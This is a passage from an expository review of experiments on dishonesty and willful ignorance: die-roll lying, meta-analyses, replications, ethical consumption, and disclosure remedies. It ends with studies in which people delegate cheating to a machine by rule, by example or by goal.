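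All three groups clearly lied, but it is less clear that they did so by reporting the best number they had seen. A statistical test could not distinguish two of the three groups from the best-of-three pattern, and Bassarak and colleagues take this as support for the original finding. But the averages are too low for that pattern, which would produce an average of 4.96, while the plausible range for each group ends below 4.9. The overall average of 4.34 would fit if a little over half of the students reported their best roll and the rest told the truth. It would also fit if a third of them reported a six whatever they had rolled.

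The students also reported their second and third rolls, which earned them nothing. If many had used a high later roll as an excuse, those who saw higher later rolls should have reported higher first rolls. There was no such relationship (p = 0.85). This counts against the theory if the students were truthful about the later rolls. But a student who rolled a 2 and then a 5 may have swapped them in her report so that her answers were consistent, and enough swapping could hide the relationship. Forgetting probably doesn't explain the high reports, because nearly all the students said they could remember their rolls well.

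The evidence on imagined alternatives is more indirect. Bassarak and colleagues cite a study in which people read that they were late for work and had seen a traffic jam on the other side of the road. They used the jam as an excuse, although it had not delayed them. In another study, imagining an event made people associate it more strongly with truth, even when they knew it was false. Neither study tested whether people lie for money after only imagining a better roll. In Göttingen, students who described themselves as more creative reported higher numbers, perhaps because they could invent better excuses. But the correlation was only 0.21, and creative people may differ from others in many ways.

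A person may also misreport a number without quite noticing. In a 2015 experiment by Pittarello and colleagues, participants saw several dice on a screen and were paid according to the number they reported for the die closest to where a cross had just appeared. When it was hard to tell which die was closest, they tended to make mistakes in their own favor by reporting a higher number from a nearby die. The experimenters knew the right answer each time, so they didn't have to infer the mistakes from a group average. However, some participants may have lied deliberately, while others may have looked longer at the number they were hoping for and sincerely believed it was closest. It is also unclear whether the addition errors in Exley and Kessler's experiments were deliberate.

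### How much people lie overall

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies in which 44,390 people in 47 countries privately observed a random outcome, such as a die roll or coin flip, and were paid according to what they reported. To compare the studies, they put every report on a scale from −1 for the lowest payment to 1 for the highest, with 0 for the expected payment from honest reporting. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. On a die that pays $1 a point, that is an average report of about 4.1.

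Larger rewards hardly changed how much people lied, even though the maximum gain ranged from a few cents to $50. People who made repeated reports lied less. In most of the studies the money came from the experimenter, but people behaved very similarly in almost a dozen studies where it came from another participant.

The average of 4.34 in Göttingen is only a little higher than 4.1, and chance could account for most of the difference. Comparing the two averages does not isolate the effect of extra rolls, because the pooled studies used different people and procedures, and participants in some of them also rolled more than once. Bassarak and colleagues had no group that rolled only once, so they could not measure that effect either. They report that Abeler and colleagues found more cheating when participants were told to test the die first. This fits the idea that extra rolls provide an excuse,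 although studies with this instruction may also differ in other ways.

In almost every version of the pooled studies with six outcomes, people reported the second-best outcome more than one-sixth of the time. Someone who rolls a 2 and reports a 5 may have seen a 5 on another roll, but they may also think a 6 would look suspicious.

Abeler and colleagues tested this concern for appearances in new experiments, including one in which people drew from an urn with either 10% or 60% winning draws. The estimated share of people who lied after a losing draw was almost 30 percentage points higher when winning draws were more common. To see why, suppose 30% of losers always lied. With a 10% chance of winning, 37 out of 100 people would claim to have won, and 27 of them would be lying. With a 60% chance, 72 would claim to have won and only 12 would be lying, so a claim to have won would be much more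 believable. The dictators who gave exactly $1 when chance often imposed that amount seem to have reasoned similarly.

People also lied less when a computer made the draw and the experimenters could recover the true result. Only two of the explanations that Abeler and colleagues considered fit their data, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest. The wish to be seen as honest can't explain why extra rolls would increase lying, because the experimenter sees the same report either way. If the three-roll effect is real, it must arise mainly because extra rolls make it easier for people to feel honest while lying.

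Another meta-analysis, *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach and colleagues, 2019), estimated that 52% of people lie in die-roll tasks but only 30% in coin-flip tasks. The difference would make sense if people prefer lies they can justify, because someone who rolls a die can add a point or two, while someone who flips a coin must tell the truth or report the opposite result.

Data Colada, a blog that examines published research, argues that these averages are close to meaningless. For dice, the meta-analysis estimated the share of liars from the lowest outcome alone. If 60 people roll a die, about 10 should report a 1, so if only five do, the estimate is that half of the participants lied. But people who roll a 1 have the most to gain from lying, and there are few of them. In one study, 60 students flipped a coin four times and earned €1 for each tails they reported. Only about four of them should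 have had no tails, and because nobody reported none, the meta-analysis counted all 60 as liars. (It classified this as a die-roll task because there were more than two possible results.)

The coin-flip average also included 48 versions of one experiment in which people could lie to win a chocolate. Counting that experiment once would raise the average from 30% to 35%. Gerlach and colleagues corrected some errors that Data Colada had found, left out the smallest samples, and still estimated 50% for dice and 30% for coins. But they agree that only controlled experiments can show why the tasks differ.

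The meta-analysis by Gerlach and colleagues also found that dishonesty varied with the size of the reward, the effect on other people, and participants' age and gender, and that it was more common in laboratories than in the field. The result on rewards seems to conflict with Abeler and colleagues' finding that reward size hardly matters. But the meta-analysis also included tasks in which participants could lie directly to another person or about how many problems they had solved, and people may respond differently to money in those tasks.

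### Failed replications and disputed data

A 2008 paper by Mazar, Amir and Ariely helped popularize the idea that people lie only as much as their self-image allows. Their participants solved number puzzles, reported how many they had solved, and destroyed the answer sheet. Those who had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues repeated the experiment in many laboratories in *Registered Replication Report*, and the reminder did not reduce cheating.

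Researchers who repeated an Israeli experiment reported that people who had just won a competition were not significantly more likely to cheat, contrary to the original experiment's well-known claim (Medical Xpress, 2022). A sense of entitlement also made no clear difference, but people who disliked inequality cheated less.

In 2021, the journal *PNAS* retracted a 2012 paper on whether signing a form at the top makes people more honest, after Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated data in one of its experiments. Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely, two of its five authors, have both denied fabricating data. They had also published the finding that creative people cheat more, but the correlation in Göttingen comes from separate data.

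This problem also doesn't undermine the broader finding that people lie, but much less than they could. Gino and Ariely contributed only a small share of the participants in the 90 studies, and Abeler and colleagues found the same reluctance to lie in new experiments with more than 1,600 people.

The claim that irrelevant rolls increase lying has much less support. The original comparison of one roll with three had 129 participants. Abeler and colleagues obtained its raw data, but this doesn't show whether the effect would recur with new people. The Göttingen experiment had no one-roll group, and it was not a fully independent check because Shalvi worked on both experiments.

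A computerized version could test the claim more directly. *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty* describes a three-roll task on participants' phones, in which the first roll is never a six, so everyone has room to lie. If the program records all three rolls, researchers can see whether someone who lies picks a number she actually saw. They would still need a group that rolls only once, and participants might lie less if they suspect that the program keeps a record. (A later section covers experiments in which people have machines report die rolls for them.)

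## Ignoring how products are made

Nearly everyone buys things without knowing how the workers or animals behind them were treated. A shopper who picks the cheaper jeans and never asks who sewed them resembles a dictator who takes the $6 without clicking to see what the other player gets. But she also has more innocent reasons not to ask. Finding out takes time, labels can be vague, and she may doubt that one purchase makes any difference.

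### Caring about the answer but not asking

*Willful Ignorance in the Request for Product Attribute Information* (Ehrich and Irwin, 2005) reports that consumers who care about an ethical attribute, such as a company's labor practices, use information about it when they have it but often don't request it. Ehrich's thesis, also titled *Willful Ignorance*, describes three studies that compared people's requests for such information with how much they used it in a conjoint task. In a conjoint task, people evaluate products that differ in several ways, and the researcher works out how much each feature affects their evaluations. Someone who is willfully ignorant in this sense might rate every desk made from rainforest wood lower but not ask about the wood when given the chance.

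People who cared about the issue were especially likely to avoid the information. In the hidden-information game, by contrast, people who chose to look were more generous than people who received the information automatically. The two results may not conflict, because Ehrich measured the gap between how much information people asked for and how much they would use if they had it. Someone who gives labor practices no weight would use none, so she can't ask for less than she would use. The gap will therefore tend to be larger among people who care, even if they fail to ask only because they are in a hurry.

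The task may also exaggerate how much people care. When participants read that children made a desk, ignoring it in front of a researcher looks callous. And people in conjoint tasks usually just evaluate descriptions, so they give up nothing by rejecting the unethical desk.

### Avoiding distress or wanting an excuse

According to Ehrich, people ignore how products are made because they want to avoid unpleasant emotions, especially anger. A woman who expects to be furious with a company for using child labor may avoid the subject for the same reason that she avoids sad films, and she would have that reason even if she had no plans to buy anything. By contrast, someone who wants an excuse avoids the subject because learning the answer might oblige her to pay more, so she has no reason to avoid it when she isn't buying. Guilt is harder to classify, because a shopper feels it about her own purchase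 and can escape it by not knowing.

An experimenter could separate distress from excuses by making the facts less upsetting but equally relevant. *Unpalatable truths* comes close to this test by using information about animals' minds. In Britain and the United States, the more committed people were to eating meat, the sooner they closed pop-ups about the minds of food animals. Their commitment made little difference when the information was about the minds of pets or about unintelligent food animals.

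Squeamishness is a poor explanation for avoiding a description of a clever pig, because the description is not gruesome. It is inconvenient mainly for someone who wants to eat pork. But the researchers did not assign participants' level of commitment to meat, and committed meat eaters may have avoided the description because they expected a lecture.

In a 2025 study, *Appetite for Ignorance*, Droz and colleagues asked whether eating meat causes people to avoid information about its harms. Grossman and Hua describe the results as mixed, and say the study shows how much such conclusions can depend on the details of an experiment.

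### Forgetting bad news and resenting people who ask

Shoppers may forget unwelcome facts about how a product was made, even after learning them. *That's Not How I Remember It* (Reczek, Irwin and colleagues, 2018) found that people remember an ethical attribute better when a product does well on it than when it does badly. In one study, 60% of participants who read about a desk made with wood from a tree farm later remembered the source correctly, compared with 45% when the wood came from a rainforest, according to The Lantern, a student newspaper at Ohio State University. Gizmodo Australia reports that participants had memorized the source beforehand, so they hadn't just skipped it, and that they still remembered the desks' quality and price. Later experiments with online participants found the same pattern, including one about jeans made with or without child labor.

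Guessing could produce the same figures. Suppose 40% of participants remember the wood, whichever kind it was. If a third of the others guess a tree farm and one in twelve guess a rainforest, 60% will be right about the tree-farm desk and 45% about the rainforest desk. Guessing a tree farm more often would be reasonable, since a typical desk is not made from rainforest wood.

Guessing explains another of Reczek's findings less well. She told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that people are more likely to remember ethical information when the issue seems less morally important. In her account, people feel torn between the product they want and the one they think they should buy, and forgetting ends the conflict. Forgetting could therefore be an excuse, or it could just spare people an unpleasant thought.

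According to a blog post from Oxford University Press, participants in a final study considered it more acceptable to forget that a product was unethical than to remember and ignore it. The Frankfurt recipients described earlier were similarly lenient toward ignorance. Forgetting therefore works as an excuse with other people, but this doesn't show that people forget in order to have one.

In a 2016 study by Zane and colleagues, cited by Serra-Garcia and Szech (2019), consumers disparaged people who looked for information so that they could buy more ethical products. A customer who asks where the cotton came from shows other shoppers that they could have asked too. If they decide that she is self-righteous, they no longer have to compare themselves with her. But some people may find such customers annoying for other reasons. If the motive is to protect an excuse, people who passed up the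 information should judge these customers more harshly than people who never had the chance to see it.

### Buying virtual products with real money

In *When do people exploit moral wiggle room?* (Momsen and Ohndorf, 2019), 274 participants in Innsbruck shopped in a small laboratory market. Each made 26 purchases, with €10 to spend each time. The first purchase counted toward the payments, as did one of the other 25, drawn at random at the end. The products were virtual, so buyers gained only by choosing the cheaper one and keeping the rest of their money. For some participants, the product they chose also changed another participant's earnings, and for others it changed how much the researchers spent on carbon offsets, which pay for cuts in emissions elsewhere.

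Some buyers saw which effect belonged to which product. Others had to click a button to find out, either for free or for a fee of at most about 12 cents, which was less than 1% of their expected earnings.

Some of the purchases had the same payoffs as the conflict state of the 2007 hidden-information game, but in euros instead of dollars. The cheaper product was the selfish option. The table shows what buyers did in these cases.

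| What the purchase affected | Information | Did not look | Bought the cheaper product, main analysis | Bought the cheaper product, all purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | Visible | – | 39% | 39% |
| Another participant | Free click | 15% | 36% | 34% |
| Another participant | Small fee | 55% | 56% | 52% |
| Carbon offsets | Visible | – | 30% | 30% |
| Carbon offsets | Free click | 7% | 26% | 24% |
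| Carbon offsets | Small fee | 34% | 42% | 38% |

When buyers could look at the effects for free, nearly all did, and buyers were no more selfish than when they saw the effects automatically. In the pooled laboratory estimate, by contrast, 40% avoided the information and generous choices fell by 15.6 percentage points.

Momsen and Ohndorf suggest that the market setting prevented people from using ignorance as an excuse. They cite a 2018 experiment by Felgendreher with ethically certified goods that also found no such effect. But their experiment differed from the usual game in other ways. Buyers who could affect another participant did not yet know whether they would be the buyer or the recipient, which may have made them think more about the recipient. Repeated purchases are a less likely explanation, because people did not know at the first purchase that more would follow, and they behaved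 much the same then as later.

The fee strongly affected how many people looked. Momsen and Ohndorf argue that it gave buyers an extra excuse, which they used mainly when a small sacrifice would have helped a lot. The journal version, Momsen and Ohndorf (2020), has the same conclusion.

The evidence for this effect is weaker than it first appears. The main analysis leaves out purchases of the more expensive product by buyers who didn't look, on the grounds that they gave up money without knowing whether it would help or hurt the other side. These purchases were only 2.3% of the data. But when the two sides' interests conflict, the more expensive product is the generous one, so leaving these purchases out can only make buyers look more selfish. The exclusion also affects only the groups that could avoid looking.

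Each person also made many purchases, so the purchases are not independent observations. In an analysis that includes every purchase and corrects for this, none of the differences in selfish choices between hidden and visible effects is significant at the 0.05 level. The rise from 39% to 52%, for example, has a p-value of about 0.13. With about 45 people per group, a real effect of that size could easily go undetected.

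Selfish people have no use for the information, so a fee also gives them a reason not to look. When carbon offsets were at stake, 34% did not pay to look, and 30% bought the cheaper product when they were shown the effects. Selfishness could therefore explain nearly all of the decisions not to look. When another participant was affected, 55% did not look and 39% chose selfishly with full information, so selfishness could explain all but 16 percentage points.

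A fee of 12 cents should put off few people who care only about the payoffs. In the earlier benchmark, the fee raises the value of θ at which looking is worthwhile from 0.25 to 0.31. So the 16 points may come from people who wanted an excuse, but also from people who disliked paying for a click or didn't think the choice through.

### Pig farms and canteen meals

Real shoppers buy things they want to use or eat, and they often have some idea of how companies make them. *Willful Ignorance*, a 2017 survey of 1,000 people in Oklahoma by Bell, Norwood and Lusk, found that about a third admitted to being willfully ignorant about how farmers raise pigs. When offered a picture of the housing for pregnant pigs, a third chose to look at a blank screen instead. Guilt was one of the motives. But the survey can't show whether these people went on to buy more pork.

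Epperson and Andreas Gerster measured what people ate. In a laboratory experiment in Bonn and Mannheim, they had participants choose between a five-minute virtual-reality video about the lives of pigs in intensive farming, narrated as if by a pig, and a second viewing of a tour of the German central bank. Both videos were the same length and used the same headset, so nobody could save time or effort by avoiding the pig video. Most participants did not expect to find the second tour informative or entertaining, so they are unlikely to have chosen it for its own sake.

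Participants made 11 choices between the videos, each with a different payment, from €8 extra for watching the farm video to €8 extra for watching the bank video again. The researchers then picked one of these choices at random and carried it out. Because chance helped determine who saw the farm video, the researchers could compare people who saw it with people who didn't but were equally keen to avoid it. Afterwards, participants chose between canteen vouchers for a meal with meat and one without, and half of them won the voucher they chose. The researchers also tracked what participants bought in the university canteens before and after the experiment.

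About 30% preferred the bank when the payments were equal. Seeing the farm video made people about 12 percentage points less likely to choose a voucher for a meal with meat, and 6 to 9 points less likely to buy meat in the canteens. Most of the drop in canteen meat purchases came in the first few days, and it was undetectable after about a week.

These figures suggest that avoidance had a modest effect on what people ate. If the 30% who avoided the video would have responded like everyone else, letting them avoid it raised the share of meat vouchers by about 4 points (30% of 12). If they would have responded twice as strongly, the increase would be 5 to 6 points. In the canteens, the same calculation gives an increase of 2 to 3 points if everyone responds equally, and that increase would last only a short time.

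Whether avoiders respond more strongly than others to the information also matters for understanding their motive. The published version of the study, *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior* (2026), reports that people who prefer to avoid the information are particularly responsive to it, though their response vanishes within two weeks. The 2021 version found only suggestive evidence of this in the laboratory and no clear pattern in the canteens. The pandemic had kept the researchers from reaching their planned sample of 500.

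If avoiders do respond more, some of them must care about pigs. Many would be like the woman in the self-signaling example, who prefers not to know because the information would probably make her spend a dollar on someone else. But people who find animal suffering unbearable would also avoid the video, and would lose their appetite for meat if they had to watch it. A vegetarian might choose the bank for the same reason, though she has no selfish choice to excuse. Epperson and Gerster list protecting one's self-image and avoiding bad feelings among several motives that could have contributed.

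The short duration of the effect also fits a strong emotional reaction. If the video had mainly corrected people's beliefs about farms, they would have had the same reason to avoid meat two weeks later, unless they had forgotten what they saw or found other ways to justify eating it.

Some evidence links avoidance in laboratory games to avoidance in daily life. Epperson and Gerster cite a 2020 study by Serra-Garcia and Szech in which people's preferences for moral information in a game predicted whether they got information about the living conditions of dairy cows. But avoidance varies widely, even among environmental topics. In an online survey by d'Adda and colleagues, which Epperson and Gerster also cite, a majority preferred not to learn about the environmental effects of air conditioning, whereas in Innsbruck people made only 9% of choices affecting carbon offsets without clicking for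 free information.

Outside the laboratory, people who skip the film about pigs don't have to watch a tour of a central bank instead, so they also save five minutes. Epperson and Gerster therefore expect free information to have little effect unless people are also compensated for their time, because many of those who would respond to it won't watch. A researcher who counted everyone who skipped the film would find much more avoidance than 30%, but could not tell how many people were avoiding learning about the pigs and how many were just busy.

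## Defaults, prominent information and compulsory disclosure as remedies

Defaults and prominent information should work best on people who weren't paying attention. Someone who skips a film about pig farms because she is busy may watch it if it is hard to miss. But if she skips it so that she can go on enjoying bacon, she may look away again, or watch it and decide that one purchase makes no difference. Most people who avoid information may simply not be paying attention, since Exley and Kessler attribute only 14% to 34% of avoidance to image concerns.

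The pooled experiments described earlier suggest that getting everyone to look at the information, without changing anything else, would raise the share of generous choices from about 39% to 55%, while about 45% of people would still keep the money.

### Changing the default

In the usual hidden-information game, a dictator who does nothing stays ignorant. *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (Grossman, 2014) compared this default with two alternatives.

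| What the dictator had to do | Stayed ignorant |
|---|---|
| Click to see the recipient's payoffs | 45% |
| Click either to see them or not to see them | 25% |
| Click to avoid seeing them | 3% |

Inattention could explain most of the drop in avoidance from 45% to 25%. When Exley and Kessler made participants choose explicitly, avoidance fell by about as much among people who were dividing money between two strangers and so had no selfish choice to excuse.

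The drop from 25% to 3% is harder to explain this way, because dictators in the second version had to answer a question about the information. Some may have wanted an excuse only if they could get it without asking. A dictator who never clicked can tell herself that she didn't think of it, which is less believable after she has pressed a button to hide the facts. But purely selfish dictators may do whatever takes the fewest clicks. They would then see the payoffs under the third default and still keep the money, so a 42-point drop in ignorance doesn't mean that another 42% of dictators became generous.

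According to Grossman and Hua, a study by Moyal and Schurr also found large default effects in decisions affecting the environment. But an explicit choice does not always reduce ignorance so much. In Larson and Capra's small experiment, about half of the dictators opened the folder that kept them ignorant.

### One screen or two

The layout of a decision can also affect whether people remain ignorant. In the standard treatment of *Unwillingly Informed* (Grossman, Hua and colleagues, 2025), dictators could choose A, choose B or reveal the payoffs, all on one screen. Choosing A or B ended the game. In another treatment, one screen asked only whether they wanted the information, and they chose between A and B on the next. This reduced the ignorance rate from roughly 70% to 30%.

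On the single screen, a dictator who notices that A pays her more can click A and finish. The separate screen makes her consider the information before taking the money. This could help dictators who overlooked the third option, but also embarrass any who were glad to have missed it.

Grossman's earlier data showed no such effect. Grossman and Hua report that ignorance rates were nearly identical in a version with separate screens, which Grossman published in 2014, and an unpublished version with one screen. The 2014 participants came from a university, while those in the later study came from an online platform, where people may be in more of a hurry. The two studies also implemented the screens differently. According to the registry entry *Strategic Ignorance in the Presence of Bystanders* (2022), the later team's first attempt to replicate the 2007 result in the basic game, with 116 pairs,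 failed, and they succeeded only in a new attempt. A designer who wants people to notice a fact should therefore test the actual screen instead of assuming that separate screens work better.

The order in which people learn the payoffs may also matter. *First Show Me the Money* describes an experiment in which 58% of dictators chose selfishly when they saw their own payoff before deciding whether to look at the recipient's, compared with 25% when they saw their own only after deciding. The researchers argue that this contradicts the explanation in the 2007 paper. People who have just seen what they can earn may stop thinking about anyone else. But the result could also fit excuse-seeking, because a dictator who doesn't yet know what the selfish option pays has less reason to want an excuse for taking it.

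### Paying people to look

Serra-Garcia and Szech (2022), in *The (In)Elasticity of Moral Ignorance*, measured how people respond to the price of information. Each participant received an envelope that either contained a $10 donation to the Malaria Consortium, a charity that fights malaria in Africa, or was empty, with equal probability. Participants could take $2.50 for themselves, choose the envelope unopened, or open it before deciding. They made this choice nine times, with terms for opening the envelope that ranged from paying $2 to receiving $2.

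In two experiments with 1,559 participants in total, small incentives changed the share who looked at the information by 33 to 41 percentage points. The most selfish participants avoided it most often and also responded most to the incentives.

People could respond this strongly even if they were not giving up a valuable excuse. Someone who will take the $2.50 whatever is in the envelope has no use for the information, so a 10-cent charge is enough to stop her looking and a 10-cent payment is enough to persuade her to look. In two comparison games, the envelope contained money for the participant instead of a donation. Looking was then worth $1.25 on average to anyone who cared about her own earnings, so a few cents should have made little difference. Serra-Garcia and Szech found a weaker response to small incentives in those games, but simple selfishness would also produce that result.

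Some of the people who look only because they are paid will therefore take the $2.50 anyway. Others may open the envelope for the 10 cents, find the donation and decide to give it. An organization that pays people to read a report should count how many act differently afterwards, not just how many read it.

Serra-Garcia and Szech also note that two earlier studies found little effect from small payments for looking, although small charges deterred many people. Removing a fee, or making the facts easier to find, may therefore be a safer policy than offering a reward.

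Another approach is to make the generous option cheaper. In *Inconvenient Truths*, van der Weele (2013) reports that people stayed ignorant and acted selfishly more often when the fair option cost them more, but the size of the other person's benefit had little effect. If people cared only about payoffs, halving the cost of fairness should have had the same effect as doubling the benefit. The result suggests that people focus more on what they might lose than on what the other person might gain. If so, subsidizing the fair option lets more people afford to be fair and makes more people willing to find out what fairness requires.

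### Telling people what others do

In their second experiment, Serra-Garcia and Szech told some participants what other people considered right. More than 70% of people thought it appropriate to open the envelope, and inappropriate to leave it closed and take the money. One message encouraged looking, and another discouraged ignorance and selfishness. Neither significantly increased the share who looked. The second message increased donations, but selfish participants may have looked slightly less often after reading it. This decrease was only marginally significant, but would be expected if the message made the facts more uncomfortable to learn.

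Hua (2025), in *I Didn't Know Either*, instead told most participants that 10%, 30% or 70% of people in a similar experiment had stayed ignorant. All 1,020 participants had first guessed how common looking was in earlier experiments. The three figures came from actual experiments, so Hua could vary the message without lying. The table's percentages for the three messages are calculated from the published total and the differences between groups.

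| Share of earlier participants who, according to the message, stayed ignorant | Participants who stayed ignorant |
|---|---|
| No message | 32% |
| 10% | about 32% |
| 30% | about 36% |
| 70% | about 44% |

Ignorance was 8 to 12 points lower after the two messages that said most people looked than after the one that said most did not. Hua presents this as a promising result for a light intervention. But the two encouraging messages did not reduce ignorance compared with no message. The clearest change was that people looked less after hearing that few others did. An honest campaign could therefore increase ignorance where it is already common.

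Most participants had already expected the majority to look, so they learned little from hearing that most people did. The 217 who expected at least half to stay ignorant had more to learn. Without feedback, 63% of them avoided the information, compared with 22% of everyone else. The message that only 10% had stayed ignorant reduced their avoidance by about 20 points compared with the other groups. Messages like this may be useful for people who wrongly believe that nobody looks, but this estimate rests on only about 50 people who saw the message.

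The 32% who stayed ignorant without a message is also well below the rates above 60% in other studies with similar online participants. Hua suggests the rate was lower because guessing what others do reminded people of the norm. But this compares separate studies, and Hua's participants also previewed the decision screen and had to pass comprehension checks, which would both reduce inattention. In *Belief Elicitation as Behavioral Design*, Hua (2025) registered an experiment to test directly the effect of asking for these guesses, both in the hidden-information game and in a private die-roll task.

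### Blaming people for not looking

If ignorance protects people from blame, observers could make it less appealing by blaming people for not looking. Serra-Garcia and Szech cite Krupka and Weber's ratings of the 2007 game on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Taking the higher payoff knowing that it hurt the recipient scored −0.705, but taking it without looking scored 0.175.

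In *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?*, Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014) let third parties punish dictators after seeing the dictators' choices and the outcome. When the outcome was unfair, they punished dictators who had stayed ignorant less harshly than those who had looked and chosen the same outcome. But they also punished dictators for staying ignorant when the outcome turned out to be fair.

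The two effects can cancel out. Suppose observers take $4 from a dictator who knowingly causes an unfair outcome and $3 from one who causes it without looking. When the choice turns out to be harmless, they take nothing from a dictator who looked and $1 from one who didn't. If the two outcomes are equally likely, a dictator who will take the money regardless loses $2 on average whether or not she looks. If observers punished only unfair outcomes, she would lose an average of $2 by looking but only $1.50 by not looking.

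Outside the laboratory, people rarely hear about a careless choice that hurt nobody. If people are punished for ignorance only when a bad outcome exposes it, ignorance still mostly protects them from punishment. A rule that requires people to check for possible harm in advance, and penalizes them for not checking, would work better if someone can tell whether they checked.

### When someone else reveals the facts

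Compulsory disclosure removes the choice not to know. *Unwillingly Informed* tested something close to it by adding a third participant, the informer. After the dictator chose A or B, or asked to see the payoffs, the informer could have them shown to the dictator even if the dictator hadn't asked. The informer earned the same either way. According to *Experimental Design*, the plan for the study, the dictator could then change her decision, and the screen filled in her first choice by default.

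Almost half of the dictators tried to avoid the information and received it anyway. According to the abstract of the 2026 journal version of *Strategic Ignorance in the Presence of Bystanders*, most of them then changed their choice to help the recipient, even when it cost them money. The rough count from the pooled experiments suggests a somewhat smaller response, since about 18 of the 40 people who did not look would have shared if they had known.

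Dictators may have responded partly to being asked again, or to learning that another participant thought they should know. To test this, the researchers planned a version in which the informer could state a preference but not reveal anything. *Unpacking moral wiggle room*, by contrast, concludes that generosity depends on people's preferences for information, not on the information itself. The dictators who changed their minds are hard to reconcile with a strong form of that claim.

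A dictator who changes her mind after being told the facts may have avoided them deliberately or merely overlooked the option to see them. To get better evidence of motive, the researchers let some dictators reward the informer at no cost to themselves. Grossman and colleagues report that most did, but that those who had received bad news against their wishes were more likely to refuse. This suggests that the news was unwelcome, although a dictator who had merely overlooked the option might also resent a message that cost her a dollar.

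Dictators were no more likely to seek out the information themselves when they knew in advance that an informer might reveal it. An earlier Norwegian study by Lind, Nyborg and Pauls had found that they were more likely to, so it is unclear whether the threat of disclosure alone leads people to seek information.

### What disclosure costs

Information can make people feel worse without making them more generous. Suppose a dictator in the standard game would feel 80 cents' worth of guilt if she knew she had harmed the recipient, and 20 cents' worth if there were an even chance that she had. Choosing B instead of A costs her a dollar, which is more than her guilt in either case, so she chooses A whatever she learns. Disclosure raises her average guilt from 20 cents to 40 without benefiting the recipient.

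The second person would feel $2 worth of guilt if she knew that choosing A caused harm, and 40 cents' worth if she knew only that there was an even chance of it. Once informed, she takes B whenever A would cause harm, which costs her 50 cents on average. She is 10 cents worse off than if she had stayed ignorant, but the recipient gains an average of $2. Whether disclosure does more good than harm depends on how many people resemble each of the two. In these invented cases, the good from informing one person like the second outweighs the harm from informing several like the first.

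Paying people to look at the information avoids some of this discomfort, because anyone who would feel worse than the payment is worth can decline, but those people then remain uninformed. For norm messages, Serra-Garcia and Szech estimated the tradeoff using a model in which people feel moral discomfort when they knowingly act selfishly. The negative message increased donations and had little effect on this discomfort, so they concluded that it improved welfare overall, though they describe the estimate as suggestive.

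People who avoid information because it distresses them may need a different remedy. The University of Zurich reports that in a 2026 study by Balietti and colleagues, people were more willing to face difficult information about a health risk if they believed they could do something about it. The researchers recommend combining bad news with practical steps. This might fail with people who want an excuse for selfishness. If a shopper avoids the facts about a factory because they upset her, learning that she can help should make her readier to look. But if she avoids them so that she can keep buying the factory's cheap jeans, learning that she can help gives her another reason not to look.

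### Switching to another excuse

The disclosure in the informer experiment was hard to escape, but in everyday life people can often choose who informs them. Soraperra, van der Weele and colleagues (2023), in *The Social Construction of Ignorance*, paired decision-makers with senders who knew how a choice would affect others. The senders suppressed almost 30% of the inconvenient information, partly because of what they thought the decision-makers wanted. Decision-makers chose selfishly more often than when they could get the information themselves.

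Grossman and Hua describe a version of the experiment in which advisers competed for clients. Decision-makers who disliked the information sought out advisers who suppressed it, so the presence of people who could inform them made little difference to ignorance or generosity. This is the most direct evidence that people find ways to avoid being informed by others. A law requiring advisers to disclose a harm would prevent this only if it applied to all of them. In another experiment that Grossman and Hua cite, by Mol, Soraperra and van der Weele, some informers went along with the dictator's wish not to know, but most followed their own preference.

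People can also avoid compulsory disclosure by leaving. Many dictators in the exit experiment described earlier gave up a dollar to avoid playing, and Serra-Garcia and Szech cite several studies in which people avoided requests for donations. If a canteen makes everyone watch a film about pigs before ordering, some customers may buy their ham sandwiches elsewhere. The canteen would sell less meat, and its managers might conclude that the film had worked, even though those customers were eating as much meat as before.

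People who stay and learn the facts still have other excuses. They may forget what they saw, as some of Reczek's participants did, or point to a small chance that their donation will fail. Disclosure can also give people an excuse, as when donors used charities' performance ratings as a reason to keep their money. But the Pittsburgh students who avoided information were not especially likely to discount risky donations, so we can't assume that everyone who loses one excuse will look for another.

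None of these experiments took ignorance away as an excuse and then measured whether the same people used risk instead. A researcher could test this with four groups. Two groups would choose whether to give to a charity that is certain to receive the money, and the other two would face a 5% chance that the money is lost. In each pair, one group could avoid learning how much good the gift would do, and the other would have to see it. Suppose disclosure raised the share of generous choices by 16 percentage points when the gift was certain to arrive, but by only 6 when it might be lost. A 5% risk barely reduces the gift's expected value, so most of the 10-point difference would probably come from people using the risk as an excuse.

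## Experiments on telling machines to cheat by rule, by example or by goal

A landlord who feels uncomfortable raising the rent can hire a management company, as described earlier, or let software set the price. He could ask for more income and leave the method to the program. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells such software, accusing it of price fixing. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) cites this case and reports a series of experiments testing whether people cheat more when they can give a machine a goal without saying how to reach it.

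### Four ways to report the same die rolls

In the first study, 597 Americans earned one cent for every point they reported on ten die rolls. Everyone saw the same ten rolls on a screen, and they added up to 35. An honest participant earned 35 cents, while one who claimed a six every time earned 60.

One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple program do it, and they instructed the program in one of three ways:

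- By rule. The participant stated which number the program should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- By example. She trained the program on one of three sets of past reports. One set was honest, one inflated some of the rolls, and one consisted entirely of sixes.
- By goal. She set a dial with seven positions, running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

The second study, with 801 people, was the same except that participants could choose to use the program or report the rolls themselves. Its figures for the three kinds of instruction cover only the people who used the program.

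| Method | Honest | Plausible range, first study | Plausible range, second study | To claim a six every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls oneself | about 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% | Eight false reports |
| Rules | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% | Five false rules |
| Training examples | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% | One choice |
| Dial | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% | One setting |

Honesty was 80 percentage points lower with the dial than with self-reporting, and 20 points lower with explicit rules than with self-reporting. Someone who tells the program to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 2 has stated the lie explicitly, so vagueness can't explain the 20-point drop. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this drop because they had reasoned that writing a dishonest rule would feel about as bad as lying in person.

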